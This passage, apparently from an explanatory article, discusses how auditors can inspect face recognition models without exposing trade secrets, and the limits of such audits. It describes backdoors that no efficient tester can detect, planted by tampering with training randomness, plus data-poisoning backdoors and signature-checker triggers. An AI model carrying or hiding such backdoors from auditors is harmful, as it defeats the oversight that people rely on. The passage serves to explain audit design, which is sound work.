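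Vendors worry that giving an auditor more than query access would expose trade secrets, and a face recognition company also holds photographs of people who may not want an auditor to see them. Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The vendor can run the auditor's tools on its own servers and return only the results. It can also give her a mock model and dataset for developing a test, then run the finished test on the real ones. This would suit a program that counts training labels. For tests that need unrestricted access, she can work at the vendor's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Contracts can impose confidentiality rules and penalties, as they do in financial auditing.

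Each of these safeguards has problems. Even without the weights, an auditor may be able to reconstruct part of the model from certain intermediate results, so the two sides need a way to settle disputes over individual requests. When the vendor runs the test, the auditor must trust that the vendor used the real model and data.

Query access carries less risk than stronger forms of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum that an audit needs, because the answers come from the system the auditor wants to assess. An auditor who inspects a copy of the weights should therefore send the same photographs to the copy and to the live service and compare the answers. Different answers would show that something is wrong, but identical answers cannot prove that the models are the same, because of the signature theorem.

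Wider access does not guarantee that the auditor will find a backdoor. She might notice the signature checker by examining the model, since the construction does not hide it. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also built backdoors that no efficient tester can detect, even with the weights and all the training data. To plant one, the trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. One of the proofs relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proofs apply to simple networks with one hidden layer of random features, so they do not show that a trainer could do the same to a modern face recognition network.

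To prevent such tampering, a customer could ask the vendor for a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training program. Proving this would take the vendor considerably more work than training alone, and the program's random numbers would have to come from the customer or from a procedure that neither side controls. This suits a vendor who only rents out computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the vendor to decide how to train the model. Even with a valid proof, somebody would have to check the training photographs, because an honest training run on poisoned photographs produces the glasses backdoor.
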